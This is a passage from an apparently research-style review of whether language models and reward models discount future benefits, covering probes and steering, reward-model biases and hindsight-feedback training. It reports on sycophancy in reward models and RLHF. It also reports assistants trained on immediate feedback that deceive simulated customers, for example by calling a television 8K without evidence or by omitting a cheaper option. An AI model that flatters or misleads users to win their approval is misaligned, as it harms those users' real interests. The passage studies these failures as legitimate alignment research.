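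Option order also distorts the results without a deadline, which are the ones that bear on patience. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the ten-year payment every time when the early payment was listed first, but only 23% of the time when the late one was, so its overall rate of 62% is weak evidence of a mild preference for waiting. Yet in Fish and colleagues' test, the same model's choices fitted an annual rate of 5.5% with a reliability of 0.82, so a model with a fairly stable rate for $100 may still have no stable answer for an investment ten years out.

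GPT-5.4 was more likely to wait when the later payment was larger. With no deadline, it chose the later payment 62.5% of the time at $100,000 and every time at $300,000. Preferring $100,000 in ten years to $20,000 in six months implies a discount rate below about 18% a year, and preferring $300,000 implies one below about 33%. These choices suggest a noisy discount rate somewhere near 18%. That is well above the rates Fish and colleagues found for earlier OpenAI models, but the prompts differ too much to say that GPT-5.4 is less patient.

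### Inside the network

If answers depend this much on wording, another option is to look for time preference inside the network. Rios-Sialer and colleagues did this in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which processes text through 36 layers. Each layer passes on a long list of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far.

The researchers first trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to tell whether an option focused on the short or the long term. The training pairs contained no words about time. In one, an organisation could focus on "Firefighting and troubleshooting" or on "Culture-building and capability development". Accuracy on new pairs rose from about 80% in the earliest layer to 99.2% in layer 26. Accuracy fell to about 50% when the researchers shuffled the labels, so the probe was not just memorising.

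A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, the researchers copied activations from one run of the model into another, a method called *activation patching*. One pair of prompts differed only in a sentence setting an eight-month deadline. The model chose $20,000 in six months with the sentence and $500,000 in ten years without it. Copying activations from the run with the deadline into the run without it moved the model only about a tenth of the way toward the early payment at layer 20, but switched the choice completely at layer 24.

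The probe, activation patching and two methods that estimate each component's influence without intervening all pointed to layers 17 to 35. An attention component in layer 24, which moves information between different parts of the text, stood out in every method except the probe. This location is fairly loose, because the range covers more than half the network and a probe on many of the same layers also detected, with 95% accuracy, whether a chain of arithmetic contained an earlier mistake. Most of the patching evidence also concerns deadlines. Only 10 of the 71 prompt pairs had no deadline in either prompt, and these show how a delay affects the model's choices when the prompts don't specify which period counts. For these pairs, the effect was concentrated in attention around layers 21 and 22.

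The researchers then tried to change the preference directly. They averaged the activations for 300 long-term options, subtracted the average for the 300 matching short-term ones, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations as it ran. Adding this *steering vector* at layer 22 raised the odds of a long-term answer relative to a short-term one by a factor of about 3.4, measured by the average probability per token on 20 test prompts. The effect was much weaker at layer 26, where the probe was most accurate.

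Steering also affected open-ended replies to 13 prompts. When asked how a team should handle a major challenge, the model wrote about resilience and shared purpose if steered toward the long term, and about deadlines and immediate communication if steered toward the short term. Another language model rated each reply from −10 (short-term) to +10 (long-term). The largest average shifts were 2.7 points toward the long term and 5.7 toward the short term. Nobody checked the ratings against human judgments. In pilot runs, stronger steering made the text incoherent.

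The steering tests didn't include Kirby's questions, so the shifts can't be converted into a change in k. The shifts also don't show that the vector changes how the model values a delayed benefit. It may mainly change whether the model writes like a strategist or like someone handling an emergency, which would be enough to explain both results. A sharper test would measure whether steering changes the amount at which the model switches from "now" to "later", and whether the change is larger for long delays than for short ones.

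### From the policy's choices to the reward model's scores

*Utility Engineering* warns against conflating reward models with a language model's own values. One reason is that the best policy in Rawat's solution inherits both the starting model's habits and the reward model's preferences. Suppose the starting model answers "later" 90% of the time. If the reward model scores both answers equally, the trained policy will still answer "later" 90% of the time. If the reward model scores "now" higher by 0.2, and the weight λ on the penalty for moving away from the starting model is also 0.2, the policy will answer "later" 77% of the time. Someone who saw only the trained policy would call it patient, even though the reward model favored "now".

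The two Qwen3-4B models show that training after the initial stage can greatly affect a model's choices. They are the same size, but with a two-year deadline one chose the late payment 82% of the time and the other 50%. However, developers change many things between versions, including example replies and reinforcement learning tasks, so this comparison isn't enough to attribute the difference to a reward model.

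A reward model mostly scores full replies to ordinary requests, so a one-word choice between two sums of money may resemble very little of its training data. The questionnaire also gives the model both amounts and both dates, whereas in the billing job the user mentions only the crash, and the policy has to work out that next month's run could skip invoices. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a repair worth 13 units in a month has a present value of about 12.95, so a policy with that rate should easily prefer it to a patch worth 10 today. If the policy writes the patch anyway, it may have failed to foresee the skipped invoices, or training may have rewarded short answers.

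The prompts also differ in whose future they concern. In Kirby's questions, the model chooses for itself or for a character, though a model has no expenses of its own. Fish and colleagues' prompt is closer to an assistant's job because the money belongs to a user. In their stated-rate test, nearly every model applied the rate it was given, which is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants assistants to respect a user's own patience. But people rarely state a rate in ordinary use, and their prompts leave out many of the consequences that matter to them.

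## Direct tests of reward-model scores

No published study appears to have compared a reward model's scores for two replies that differ only in when a benefit arrives, though anyone can run this test on an open-weight reward model. The studies that vary the delay tested policies instead. In one of them, *Sparks of Rationality*, most models did not consistently choose the later payment more often as the premium rose and less often as the wait grew.

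Researchers have instead measured reward models' preferences for other traits, such as agreement, confidence and brevity. Agreement and reassurance please the user immediately, while a correction or a warning tends to help later. A reward model that favours agreement could therefore produce scores that look like discounting even if it has no time preference.

### Agreement with the user

One way to find out what a reward model favours is to vary a single feature of the prompt or reply and see how the score changes. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this with five open-weight reward models in *One Bias After Another*. Four were at or near the top of a standard leaderboard, and the fifth, DeBERTa, was older and weaker. To test for *sycophancy*, meaning undue agreement with the user, they took questions on which a model scored the correct answer highest. They then added a suggested answer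 to the user's message and checked whether the model now favoured that answer.

| Reward model | Sided with a wrong suggestion | Sided with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | nearly 100% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

All of these models scored the correct answer highest before the user expressed a view, so an inability to identify the correct answer doesn't explain the first column. Time preference doesn't explain it either, because nothing in the questions was delayed. But in the billing job, a user might well write "I'll just catch the error, that should do it", and then the reply with the immediate benefit is also the one that agrees with the user.

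A bonus for agreeing with the user can make a reward model appear to discount the future when it doesn't. Suppose a model gives 0.1 points per unit of benefit, regardless of when the benefit arrives. The patch brings 10 units tonight and the repair brings 13 next month, so the repair should lead by 0.3. If the model also adds 0.5 to the patch's score for agreeing with the user, the patch leads by 0.2. A researcher who overlooked the bonus would solve 0.1 × (10 − 13w) = 0.2 and conclude that the model gives a unit of benefit next month only 0.62 times the weight of one tonight.

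The bonus does not depend on the delay, so the researcher would infer a weight of 0.62 at both one month and one year. This matches quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = 0.62 and no further discounting. If both benefits doubled, the inferred weight would rise to 0.81, which resembles the magnitude effect in people. The researcher could distinguish the bonus from real present bias by delaying both benefits by a year. Present bias would then shrink both benefits by the same proportion, so the repair would score higher, but an agreement bonus would keep the patch's score 0.2 above the repair's.

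### Hedges, length and the place of a warning

Fein and colleagues also put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers. All five models preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. A bias against hedging could lower the scores of advice about the future, because an honest adviser usually hedges it. "This may skip invoices next month" could lose points because of "may" rather than "next month". A fair test of time preference would need to compare it with an equally hedged claim about tonight.

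The effect of length depends on the model. For a set of school maths problems, the researchers collected wrong and correct answers, both under 200 words on average, and then had a language model pad the correct ones to about 480 words. DeBERTa's scores barely separated correct answers from wrong ones of similar length, but clearly favoured the padded correct answers. Several newer models sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the earlier bias towards long replies, and seem to have overcorrected. So if the repair takes longer to explain than the patch, the difference in length might make one reward model appear patient and another impatient, regardless of when the benefits arrive.

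The position of the warning in the reply may also matter. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) inserted false statements or harmful content at various points in replies of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The better reply in each pair had a true or harmless counterpart at the same point, so the two differed only there. A Skywork reward model caught errors best near the end of a reply, whatever the reply's length. GPT-4o, used as a judge, did worst on errors in the middle and generally did worse on longer replies.

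Huang and colleagues suggest that the Skywork model relies mostly on the later part of its input because the prompt, which comes first, is the same for both replies in every training pair. They tested errors rather than warnings, and their replies were much longer than most chat replies. Still, a model like this might score a reply higher when a warning appears in the last paragraph than when it appears in the first. Training with the token-decay version of DPO described earlier would tend to have the opposite effect, since it gives late tokens less weight.

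### Explanations checked by rewriting

Paired edits can only find the biases that somebody thought to test for. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to propose its own explanations of a reward model's scores. Given two replies and told which scored higher, it might propose that the reward model gives higher scores to friendly framing. A second language model then adds friendly framing to the lower-scoring reply and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. Training on these passes and failures taught the first model to propose explanations that pass this test.

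The test covered three reward models, with 300 new pairs of replies and three explanations for each pair. Depending on the reward model and the explainer, 38% to 48% of explanations passed in both directions. For GPT-4o without special training, the figure was 35% to 38%. Some failures may come from clumsy rewriting, but most of these explanations sounded plausible and still failed. Somebody who reads a few high-scoring replies and concludes that a reward model is impatient should expect similar odds of being right.

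He and colleagues used 50 pairs scored by one of the models, RM-Mistral-7B, to list six features that may raise a score without improving the answer: padding, formal wording, repeating the user's own details, straying into related topics, decisive or urgent wording, and precise statements of uncertainty. None is directly about time, although urgent wording would suit a reply about tonight. With so few pairs, a preference about time could easily have gone unnoticed. The feature about uncertainty suggests that "a 30% chance of skipped invoices" might score higher than "this might cause problems", at least with this model.

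The same model generally gives higher scores to plain, upfront answers, which would raise the patch's score, and to ordered sequences of steps, which would raise the repair's.

### Values inherited from the starting model

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and some of the reward model's preferences come from that language model rather than from the labellers. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* by having reward models score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This method ranks every one-token answer without sampling replies.

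The study compared ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and some on Meta's Llama, using 54 versions of the question and word lists compiled by psychologists. The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships, such as "love", lower. On average, the ten top-scoring tokens in the Gemma group included five relationship words and no achievement words, while those in the Llama group included 3.7 relationship words and 2.3 achievement words. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed, so the models weren't just scoring familiar words highly. The underlying language models showed the same split in the probabilities they gave these words, even before instruction training.

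Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from small versions of Gemma and Llama on identical preference data. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Gemma and Llama models was widest at the start, narrowed, and levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even that many didn't close the gap between either model and one built on Alibaba's Qwen.

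These tests didn't measure patience. But if patience behaves like the values they did measure, two reward models trained on the same labels could have different implicit discount rates, and neither rate would be the labellers' own. The starting model could therefore be another source of short-term preference. Scoring single tokens couldn't measure the discount rate, because one word can't describe both a benefit and its date. It could show whether a model scores "now" higher than "later", which is a much weaker finding.

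### How training amplifies a tilt

A bias in the scores affects users only if it reaches the policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived when this happens. They used the exact solution to the training problem, which multiplies each reply's probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the reply's score and λ sets how strongly training keeps the policy near its starting point. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when the replies that show it have a higher average e^(r/λ) than the replies that don't. If the policy stays close to its starting point, comparing the average scores is enough. The result holds for any behaviour that can be measured in a reply, so it covers recommending a quick patch as well as agreeing with a mistake.

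The size of the shift also depends on how often the starting model behaves that way. In the earlier example, training raised the patch's share of replies from 50% to 83%, but the same scores and penalty would raise it from 1% to only about 5%.

Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by sampling N replies and keeping the one with the highest score. This *best-of-N* selection can greatly amplify a bias. If a fifth of a model's replies agree with the user's mistake and all of them outscore the corrections, the highest-scoring of 16 replies will agree with the mistake 97% of the time.

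Actual reward-model scores favour flattery less consistently. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user expressed a false belief, generated 64 replies endorsing the belief and 64 correcting it, and scored them with public reward models. The endorsing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selection made agreement with the false belief more common on those prompts and rarer on the others. Optimising against these models should therefore push replies towards the truth on most of these prompts.

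The average tilt in a reward model's scores may not match the majority of labellers' votes, because a Bradley–Terry model averages log-odds, not percentages. For example, suppose ten pairs of replies each contain one that agrees and one that corrects. If 60% of labellers prefer agreement in nine pairs and only 1% do in the tenth, agreement wins 54% of all the votes, but its average log-odds are −0.09, so the correcting replies get slightly higher scores on average. Similarly, labellers could mildly prefer quick fixes in most comparisons and still produce a reward model that favours repairs on average, provided they almost unanimously reject a few disastrous quick fixes.

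The labels themselves may favour agreement less than people often suppose. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta graded how far replies in three human preference datasets validated the user. They took the share of comparisons in which the winning reply was more validating and subtracted the share in which it was less validating. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's crowdworker dataset, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose labellers come from five countries.

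Much of this was appropriate agreement with users who were right. When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the margin was 23.4 points in favour of validation in Chatbot Arena and 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. A reward model might still overgeneralise from the cases where users were right and learn to reward agreement itself.

When a language model does the labelling, its grading instructions also affect how the trained model behaves. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with an automated judge. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the judge's instructions stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy than when they played those values down. The researchers had chosen values likely to increase such agreement, whereas randomly chosen values increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in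 others.

### What happens when developers remove a bias

Some biases can be reduced with little loss of accuracy. To correct for hedging, Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal activations over hedged answers and subtracted the average over the same answers without the hedge. This difference gave a direction, and they removed the part of the activations that lay along it before the model computed its score. Similar corrections for length and answer order also reduced those biases in most cases, and average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed within one percentage point of the original 70.1%. The method failed for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or did some other damage.

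He and colleagues instead retrained reward models on pairs of replies, adding one of the superficial features to the worse reply. This raised RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy on a benchmark that tests for such features from 70.2% to 78.7%. An equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain didn't depend on targeting the features.

Successfully correcting one problem can cause another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a Skywork reward model and, in some runs, subtracted up to 8 points for every 100 tokens. With the largest penalty, average replies shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

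Features of replies are correlated. Long replies contain more hedges, and reward models score hedges lower, so pressure to be brief and the lower scores both push a policy to drop them. With a length penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens, a 40-token warning about next month's invoices would lower a reply's score by 3.2 points. A developer who only wanted shorter replies could end up with an assistant that neglects later consequences. A bonus for mentioning long-run effects could also go wrong, for example by filling replies with vague warnings.

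Testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of replies may not reveal the problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a real fix, a shifted bias and an overcorrection can produce identical results on such a test, even if the testers know the true quality of every reply. The damage appears in the replies the trained policy writes, which differ from those in the test set. They recommend training a policy against the corrected model, or selecting replies with it, and then measuring other features of the resulting replies. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases, and none reported enough to rule out a shifted bias.

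### Rewards implied by a trained policy

A developer who uses DPO has no separate reward model to test, but the trained policy implies one. Rearranging the exact solution gives

r(reply) = λ × ln(probability after training / probability before training),

plus a constant that is the same for every reply to a prompt. If training doubles the probability of the patch and halves that of the repair, the patch leads by λ × ln 4, or 0.69 when λ = 0.5. A separate reward model instead computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole prompt and reply.

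Separate and implicit reward models can disagree after identical training. Razin, Lin and colleagues (*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, 2025) trained both types from the same six language models, with the same preference data and loss function. The separate reward models were usually more accurate when the researchers paraphrased or translated the replies. On maths and code, which were new subjects for both types, the implicit reward models did about as well or better.

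Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to the implicit reward's heavy dependence on the particular tokens in a reply. Training that raises the reward of one reply can leave the reward of a differently worded reply with the same meaning unchanged, or even lower it. They also tested a rival explanation, that the implicit model does worse because it has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. On a puzzle about finding routes through a network, the model recognised correct routes 99.3% of the time but never wrote one.

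A discount rate estimated from a DPO policy might therefore change when "next month" is reworded as "in 30 days". Researchers would need to average over many phrasings, and even then the estimate might not match the rate of a separate reward model trained on the same labels.

### Long courses of counselling

*PRMB* comes closest of the benchmarks to testing long-run judgment. It follows 118 courses of cognitive behavioural therapy over six sessions each. The reward model scores possible replies from the counsellor, given a summary of earlier sessions, a summary of the current one and the latest exchange. The correct reply is the counsellor's line from the source case. Language models wrote the incorrect replies, each with a subtle fault from a list of 21 bad experiences that therapy clients report. Three licensed practitioners checked 200 pairs and agreed with the intended choice 86% to 94%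 of the time.

Sixteen models, a mix of reward models and language models acting as judges, picked the right reply from a pair 65% to 86% of the time. When they had to rank it above four faulty replies at once, they succeeded 40% to 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A longer history didn't always lower accuracy. The best reward model's average rose from 76% in early sessions to 81% in late ones.

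The most suggestive result is that six of the stronger models detected open misconduct by the therapist more often than harmful effects of the treatment. In paired comparisons, they detected misconduct, such as judging the client or not listening, 86% of the time, and harmful effects, such as worse problems afterwards or a loss of hope, 79% of the time. This gap is consistent with giving later harm less weight, but also with failing to detect subtle harm. The harmful effects also include unpleasant feelings during the session, which aren't delayed.

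Some of the reward models' correct choices may also reflect the style of the replies rather than the quality of the therapy. A language model prompted to misbehave wrote every wrong reply, whereas the right ones came from textbooks, published cases and a synthetic dataset. Fein and colleagues found that reward models' scores correlate weakly with how typical a reply is of particular language models.

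*PRMB* also gives the reward model summaries of what has happened over several weeks, but each comparison concerns only the counsellor's next reply, and the design does not vary how soon a harm would follow. A reward model could therefore do well by using the client's history and recognising good technique, without giving any particular weight to how the client will be doing in six weeks.

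## Training with feedback given after the consequences are known

If labels are short-sighted because labellers can't see where a reply leads, showing them the consequences should change what a model learns. Researchers have tested this by keeping the task fixed and changing when the judge scores a reply or what the judge knows. Later or better-informed feedback usually produced better assistants, but the improvement came mostly from correcting bad forecasts, which a judge can make without being impatient.

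### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran the experiments most directly relevant to the question in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). They start from U, the discounted sum of the rewards a person collects in the N steps after a conversation ends.

The *foresight value* of a conversation is the U the user expects, given what they believe when it ends. The *hindsight value* is the U a separate world model predicts. What the assistant told the user must not influence that prediction. A developer can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

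An assistant can raise the foresight value by giving advice that works out well, or by making the user expect that it will. In the billing job, adding "this fixes the problem for good" to the patch would raise the foresight value without saving any invoices. The claim could only lower the hindsight value, by discouraging the user from checking next month's run.

U depends on a discount factor, γ, but the experiments don't measure or vary it. It is used only in a theorem about how far ahead the judge needs to see. If the reward at each step can vary by 1 unit, showing the judge N steps of consequences leaves an error of at most γ^(N+1)/(1 − γ) in the comparison between two replies. With γ = 0.9, this bound is 9 units at N = 0, where Liang and colleagues place ordinary RLHF, and 0.05 units at N = 50. The judge has to see further ahead when the user is more patient, since with γ = 0.99 fifty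 steps still leave an error of up to 60 units.

### Shops, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues built three settings in which a chatbot gives advice on products, restaurants or online courses. In each setting, a customer chooses among three options, each with eight features. The chatbot can see all the features, but the customer has to ask about them. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played a customer who consulted the chatbots of two competing shops, decided what to buy, and said which shop's service was better.

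In the *immediate feedback* condition, the simulated customer compared the shops straight after deciding. Under *partial hindsight*, the customer first learned whether the chosen item had the feature they needed. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each setting and used them to train small Llama models, either with DPO or with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains the policy against a separate reward model.

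True utility was −1 if the customer bought something without the required feature and 0 if they bought nothing. For a suitable purchase, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the maximum was 1. The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
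| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. Over the course of training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose but true utility fell, whereas both rose with training on hindsight feedback. The results were similar for restaurants and courses.

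In one transcript, a customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The model trained on immediate feedback recommended a $1,010 set and described it as 8K, although the product data didn't specify its resolution. The model trained with hindsight recommended a $1,438 set that had 8K resolution.

PPO did significantly worse than DPO under immediate feedback. This is the experiment's closest evidence about a reward model, because only PPO used a separate one. But PPO also generates new replies during training, which gives it more chances to find flattering falsehoods, so the reward model may not have caused the difference.

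Partial hindsight did not eliminate one kind of deception. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $950 and $770. The assistant mentioned only the $950 model. The customer bought it, found that the racks adjusted, and had no way of learning about the cheaper one. Information the judge never sees can't affect the label, just as outcomes after a horizon cut-off can't.

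Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO, on 200 people. Each person did one shopping task, rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding, and rated it again after learning whether the item, if they had bought one, was suitable.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
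| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings are almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the second model.

### Misled customers and impatient ones

An earlier version of *RLHS* attributed the problem to "shortsighted feedback" and proposed delaying the feedback. The later version attributes it to predictions that the assistant's words can distort. Both explanations are reasons to give feedback in hindsight, but only the first allows impatience as a possible cause, and the evidence favours the second.

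Only a few screens separated the first rating from the second, and half of the participants finished the whole study in under five minutes, so impatience can't explain the fall from 3.74 to 2.65. The simulated customers also gave the required feature as their reason for buying, so they cared whether the television had 8K and believed the chatbot.

The models' behaviour on other tasks supports the same conclusion. After training only on shopping, the hindsight version of Llama-3-8B averaged 0.50 on a set of tests for made-up facts, compared with 0.44 before training and 0.43 after training on immediate feedback. Greater patience alone would not obviously lead a model to invent fewer facts.

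So labels can look short-sighted just because labellers failed to foresee the consequences. But these experiments don't show that labellers are patient, because nobody had to weigh a benefit now against a larger one later. A suitable television was better from the day it arrived, so patient and impatient labellers would have made much the same choices.

Hindsight feedback would help under either explanation, so it can't distinguish between them by itself. In the billing job, the impatient, doubtful and short-sighted labellers all counted next month's 10 units of damage as 5, each for a different reason. Suppose an experimenter told them about the damage at different times.

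| Labeller | Told nothing | Told now that it will happen next month | Told next month, once it has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Doubtful | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Short-sighted | 5 | 10 | 10 |

RLHS compares the first column with the last, where all three labellers improve by the same amount. Only the middle column distinguishes the impatient labeller from the other two. To separate impatience from poor foresight, an experiment therefore needs a condition in which labellers know exactly what will happen but it hasn't happened yet. They also have to believe it, or the doubtful labeller will keep discounting. The experimenter should then change only the date. Moving the same damage from next month to tonight would raise the impatient labeller's figure to 10 and leave the other two unchanged.

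Labellers who judge afterwards could also overcorrect. Once the invoices have gone missing, the damage is current and the relief of finishing on time is a month old, so a present-biased labeller may give the damage too much weight.

Judges who see only one outcome per reply can also favor a reply that got lucky. Suppose the patch is worth 10 units tonight but has a 30% chance of losing 30 next month, while the repair is always worth 5. The patch is then worth only 1 on average. But judges who see one simulated month and pick the reply that turned out better will choose the patch 70% of the time, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their labels will score it 0.85 higher than the repair. The RLHS experiments couldn't reveal this problem because whether a television had 8K didn't depend on chance. Showing the judge many simulated months for each reply would largely fix it.

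### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

Looking ahead one turn can change which reply a labeller prefers. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, studied ambiguous questions, such as one about "football" that could mean either of two sports. A labeller who sees only the next reply may prefer a complete answer that guesses the meaning over a clarifying question, because the question looks unfinished.

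Their alternative is to continue the conversation before labelling it. Several simulated users, each with a different meaning in mind, answer the clarifying question, and the model then gives each of them a final answer. The preferred reply is the one that leads the most users to the answer they wanted, or the direct answer if there is a tie.

To test the labels, the researchers ranked the same pairs of clarifying questions in different ways. One ranking came from Starling, a public reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn comparisons, and another from the simulated next turn. They trained three models on each ranking and scored the final answers with F1, which measures overlap with the reference answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

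| Model | Before preference training | Ranked by the reward model | Ranked by the simulated next turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Ranking responses by the simulated turn beat ranking them with the reward model, Starling, by 4.4 to 5.6 points. Discounting probably doesn't explain the gap, because the benefit of a clarifying question arrives only one message later. Starling may be bad at predicting which question will help. It also received less information, since the simulation-based ranking checked results against the reference answers. A fairer comparison would have shown those answers to a single-turn judge too.

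All the models in the table always asked a question. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues let models choose between asking and answering. Training on the simulated turns raised the share of questions that Llama 2 chose to clarify from 12% to 56%, and its F1 from 21.3 to 24.3. The trained model still wasn't good at telling when to ask. Its choices matched people's judgments of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking just as often but at random.

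### Rewards for a whole conversation

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) extended the look-ahead to several turns. It scores a reply by simulating several ways the conversation might continue and averaging their scores. Each simulated conversation earns points for completing the user's task and for engaging the user, and loses points for length. The look-ahead stops after w turns, and every turn before that counts in full, so w is a horizon cut-off rather than a discount.

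The clearest test of the horizon was on document editing. The researchers trained some versions with w = 1, 2 and 3 and others with rewards for the immediate reply alone, including one that used the same reward formula with w = 0. Looking ahead produced documents closer to the target, less text for the user to read and more engaging conversations.

In one example, a user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplied finished code that also converted everything to lower case and deleted common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other asked what the user wanted. A language model judging immediate helpfulness rated the finished code higher, but the forward-looking reward was much higher for the question once the window reached two turns.

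Wu and colleagues report average gains of 18.5% in task performance, 13.3% in efficiency and 46.3% in interactivity. They compared their trained model with one that was only prompted to ask questions, without further training, so the gains combine the effect of looking ahead with the effect of training itself. The percentages can also make the gains sound larger than they are. On maths problems, for example, a 32% gain meant that accuracy rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. The interactivity gain is the least surprising, because training rewarded high engagement ratings from a language model and the test measured much the same thing.

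In a study of 201 online workers writing short documents, satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and the work took 10.4% less time. On a set of reading questions, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, but it directly answered only 72% of the unambiguous ones, down from 90%.

Reward models usually have little chance to learn any of this from their training data. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *MUSIC* that standard preference datasets contain mostly single-turn pairs, or longer conversations that differ only in the final turn. Such data doesn't show the consequences of the replies being compared.

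Li and colleagues added 31,000 pairs of simulated conversations to about 73,000 ordinary pairs. In the worse conversation of each new pair, the assistant kept answering a slightly different question from the one the user had asked. A reward model trained on the mixture scored 87.2% on a standard benchmark, against 85.7% for one trained on the ordinary pairs alone. It was also better at choosing replies over three turns, as judged by Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had also written the added conversations. The new data taught the reward model to detect faults spread over several turns, but not to accept a worse turn now for a better one later, because the worse conversation was worse at every turn.

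A developer can also start from the final outcome and work out which turns deserve the credit. *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called ITPO. It trains a second language model to score each turn so that the sum of the scores predicts how well the conversation ended. The normalised version then divides the outcome among the turns in proportion to e^(score/η), where a larger η spreads the credit more evenly. For example, if a conversation earns 0.8, its three turns score 2, 1 and 1, and η is 1, the turns receive 0.46, 0.17 and 0.17.

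Wang and colleagues set γ = 1, so a question that makes a later answer possible loses no credit for coming early. The normalised version improved a combined score for quality and brevity by 34.4% in maths tutoring, 12.0% in document writing and 8.0% in medical advice, compared with giving every turn the same final reward. With a different training algorithm, the gains were 25.3%, 1.6% and 11.3%. More than half of the 34.4% gain came from shorter replies, as accuracy rose only from 29.1% to 32.5%. When three experts picked the best and worst turns in 32 conversations, the learned rewards matched 48 of their 64 choices, against 16 expected by chance.

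Both methods in that comparison used the conversation's known outcome, so the gain came from better credit assignment, not from replacing predicted outcomes with observed ones. The learned rewards also indicate which turns helped produce the outcome, not how much anyone minds a delay.

### When a language model supplies both the world and the verdict

All of these experiments used language models to play the users, and how well a model does this affects how useful the trained assistant is to real people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small assistant with the same judges and grading rules, changing only the simulated user. In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with a role-playing language model won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained original, no better than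 chance. The assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58.1%.

The role-playing version had earned higher rewards during training, but only its simulated partner benefited. Wang and colleagues used the same base models for their assistant and their role-playing user and didn't test the result on people, so ITPO's gains might shrink in real use. CollabLLM's gains with real writers show that role-playing simulators don't always fail.

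Simulated users also complain too little. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found the simulators too cooperative and uniformly more positive in their feedback. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap in behavior between 24 simulators and real users in coding and writing. A simulated programmer may therefore approve of the patch even after the invoices go missing.

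Liang and colleagues checked their simulated customer against people. In ten scenarios, each judged by 30 people, it always preferred the same shop as the majority. Ten scenarios is a small sample, though. A judge that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would have about a 6% chance of matching it in all ten.

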